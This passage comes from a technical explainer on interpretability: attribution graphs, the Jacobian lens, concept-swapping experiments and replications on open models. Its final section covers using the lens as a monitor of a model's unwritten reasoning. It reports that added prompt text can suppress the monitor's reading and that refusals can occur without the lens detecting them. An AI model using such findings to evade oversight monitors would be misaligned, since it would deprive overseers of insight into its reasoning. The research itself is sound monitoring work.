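Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by switching off features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The graph's total influence scores also predicted effects on the output better than a feature's activation or its direct connection to the output did.

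They then made the same change in the original model and in the frozen one, and compared the resulting changes layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over further layers, and the predicted size of a change became much less reliable than its direction.

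The researchers suspect that frozen normalization causes much of the error in size. The list (1, 7) from the transformer section shows how this could happen. Its root mean square is 5, so the layer returns (0.2, 1.4). If an intervention doubles the list, the live layer still returns (0.2, 1.4), because the root mean square doubles too. The frozen layer still divides by 5, so it returns (0.4, 2.8). In a deep network, a disturbance can grow this way at every normalization layer, whereas the real model would have limited it.

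#### Missing attention circuits

According to the paper, freezing attention makes its graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it followed the same word, "Aunt". When Haiku picks the right year from a list of multiple-choice answers, the graph traces the letter B to the position of answer B but not to the knowledge that B is correct.

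An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so one can divide it among pairs of features, one from each position. This takes a lot of computation, because two tokens with 235 active features each have up to 55,225 pairs for every attention head. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses these interactions to explain attention patterns and adds the results to attribution graphs.

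The problem probably gets worse with longer inputs. As a prompt gets longer, the answer depends more on finding the right passage, but a frozen operator holds the result of that search fixed. A method could therefore handle 100,000 tokens with little compute and still leave out the search, which is the most important step.

According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs, and an open library supports small models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Each graph describes only one prompt. The connections given by the transcoder's weights apply to all prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found them hard to interpret outside narrow tasks such as addition.

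### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cover many prompts by averaging. A transformer's residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. They differentiate its final value with respect to its value at an earlier layer $\ell$, then average over positions and prompts:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{p,\,i,\,j \ge i}\; \frac{\partial z^{(p)}_j}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,i}}.$$

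Here $h^{(p)}_{\ell,i}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ of prompt $p$, and $z^{(p)}_j$ is its final value at the same position or a later one. The result is a single matrix per layer. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's final normalization and vocabulary table $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

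The highest-scoring words are the ones that this activation, on average, makes the model more likely to output now or later. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The default version averages over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Each passage requires one backward pass per number in the residual stream, so a model with a width of 5,120 needs about five million passes in total. After that, reading an activation takes one multiplication by a stored matrix, regardless of prompt length. For a model with 40 layers of that width, the matrices take up 8.4 GB in double precision and can be reused for every prompt. Averaging over just ten passages was enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output.

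The lens uses the ordinary Jacobian, so it includes how the operator changes with the input, which a frozen operator leaves out. When the researchers held the attention weights fixed, the words they could read changed little, but the resulting directions were sometimes more effective in interventions. This agrees with the earlier evidence for freezing attention weights when predicting the effect of removing or replacing an internal component.

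#### Swapping one concept for another

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one word. To exchange a source word $s$ for a target word $t$, Gurnee and colleagues put their two directions into a matrix $V$, calculate the activation's coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$ along them, and swap the coordinates:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If the directions are the first two axes and the activation is (3, 1, 5), the swap gives (1, 3, 5). Everything outside the two directions stays the same.

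Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such replacements produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

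One possible explanation is that the direction for "ant" already contains some of the direction for "6". The researchers therefore also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

They also tested how much of a concept's effect depends on the lens directions. They found a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They then split this direction into a combination of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the lens coordinates at their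 original values.

Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step almost to zero, but barely changed scores on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification.

These are strong experiments because they make large changes to the original model and let all its nonlinear parts respond. They show that the rows of the averaged matrix identify directions the model uses, but not that the matrix describes how the later layers turn an activation into an output. The lens was worse at predicting the next token than both the logit lens and the tuned lens.

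### What averaging discards

Suppose that strengthening an activation in some direction raises a word's score by 2 in one context out of ten and lowers it by 0.2 in the other nine. The average effect is 0.02, so the lens hardly registers it. A direction that raises the score by 0.3 in every context has an average effect of 0.3. Gurnee and colleagues average over contexts to separate what a model is generally inclined to output from how it uses a concept in one context. But explaining how a model reached a particular answer requires knowing how it used the concept in that context.

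Averaging over positions discards information about where in the prompt a concept came from. The lens can show that "spider" is active at the end of the prompt, but not that "spins webs" caused this. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates these concepts. The detached Jacobian keeps a separate matrix for every token, and an attribution graph keeps the connections between features, so each retains some of this information for a single prompt.

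The lens also misses information that a model uses but is not ready to put into words. Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with a fixed line width and broke the line at about the right column, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The model evidently had a second way of tracking the length, which the lens did not detect and the swap did not alter.

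The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. These layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or an average over so many later layers may fail to find what is there.

### An averaged gradient from forward passes

Because the lens has one direction per vocabulary token, it can show "blackmail" only as "black". For words longer than one token, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens, which needs no gradients. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the activations at the ends of each word's passages, subtracted the average over other words, and corrected for correlations between the activations.

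The connection with the Jacobian comes from Stein's lemma. If $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then for a smooth function $g$

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,(x-\mu)\big].$$

The left side is an average gradient, and the right side can be computed from outputs alone. For $g(x) = x^2$, where $x$ has a mean and variance of 1, the average slope is 2. The right side is the average of $x^3$ minus the average of $x^2$, which is 4 − 2 = 2.

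The right side is also useful for quantized networks. A binary unit that returns 1 or −1 has an average slope of zero, but the right side gives 0.798 for inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. This is the slope of the unit's average output with respect to the mean input. Adding noise before a quantizer and averaging the outputs gives the same kind of slope.

The template lens is an approximation because real activations don't follow a normal distribution. In a test on 126 questions, it found hidden words of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on the longer ones. But the template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early and skipped the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does. It also takes a few hundred forward passes per word, or several million for the whole vocabulary.

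### Comparisons and replications

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts and checked how highly each lens ranked those concepts. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, with a small lead over the logit lens on two and a substantial lead on four. The tuned lens usually gave the model's eventual output instead, and on two sets it gave almost none of the intermediate concepts. Removing the direction that the Jacobian lens assigns to a concept also changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction assigned by either of the other lenses.

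A replication on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium had the opposite result. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. More data didn't change this. The Jacobian lens also comes last on next-token prediction in the original paper, so this finding doesn't contradict the paper. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words up to five positions ahead, which is more damaging because it averages over effects on later positions. The replication didn't test for hidden intermediate concepts, where the original paper reports an advantage. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

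The same replication shows how a ranking test can mislead. Keeping only the largest 1% of the matrix entries made the Jacobian lens appear to win at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, its top predictions included only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. A lens can score well by always returning common tokens, so evaluations need to check the predicted tokens as well as the score.

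Results on larger open models have been closer to the original. A reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B recovered several of the main effects with only 25 passages. In some of its prompts, though, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the evidence that the model computes the concept first was weaker there. Fitting a lens to Qwen3.5-397B with four passages took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model. Model size is therefore not the main obstacle for this method, and the results on GPT-2 suggest it may work better on larger models.

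### Reading safety-related content

Gurnee and colleagues propose the lens as a low-compute way to monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down, but they caution that the lens alone isn't sufficient. Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, tested whether lens readouts distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The main tests used four pairs of small models (135 million to 1.5 billion parameters). Each pair had a base model and a version trained further, for example to follow instructions.

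Mosafer read the lens at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered, and counted safety-related words among the top 100 at every layer. A score of 0.5 means these counts separate the two kinds of request no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The smallest base model scored 0.697 and its tuned version scored 0.581. But the tuned model's score varied by about 0.11 when Mosafer refitted the lens with different random numbers, which is nearly as large as the difference between the two models.

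The fitting method may explain some of this instability. Mosafer estimated the matrices by averaging over random directions, the shortcut that converged slowly in the query experiments. The main version measured effects only at the same position, whereas the original lens also includes effects at later positions. These scores are therefore a limited test of the original method.

Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, produced refusals in a model with about 500 million parameters, but the lens's accuracy at recognizing harmful requests fell to chance. A model can therefore refuse a request without the lens readout showing why. Mosafer also found that text added to a prompt can suppress the monitor's reading.

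Golden writes that the detached Jacobian is "extremely different" a short distance from an input. Mosafer nevertheless cites Golden's work as evidence that the Jacobian is nearly constant around an input, which would make it easier for one matrix to represent many inputs. Golden's statement is about the detached Jacobian, while the lens averages ordinary Jacobians, so neither claim establishes how much the Jacobians in that average differ. One could measure this directly by comparing the averaged matrix with the Jacobians of individual prompts.

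Mosafer's steering experiments are more informative about what the averaged matrix can predict. For each layer, Mosafer took the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and measured how strongly the lens matrix and vocabulary table amplify it, compared with random directions:

$$A_\ell = \frac{|W_U J_\ell d_\ell|}{\operatorname{median}_m |W_U J_\ell v_m|},$$

where $d_\ell$ is the direction of interest and the $v_m$ are 64 random directions, all of length 1. In the smallest tuned model, this ratio peaked at 2.79 in layer 19. If the matrix described how the model uses the direction, steering along it should have the most effect where the ratio is high. Mosafer concludes from the steering results that the ratio is "descriptive, not causal".
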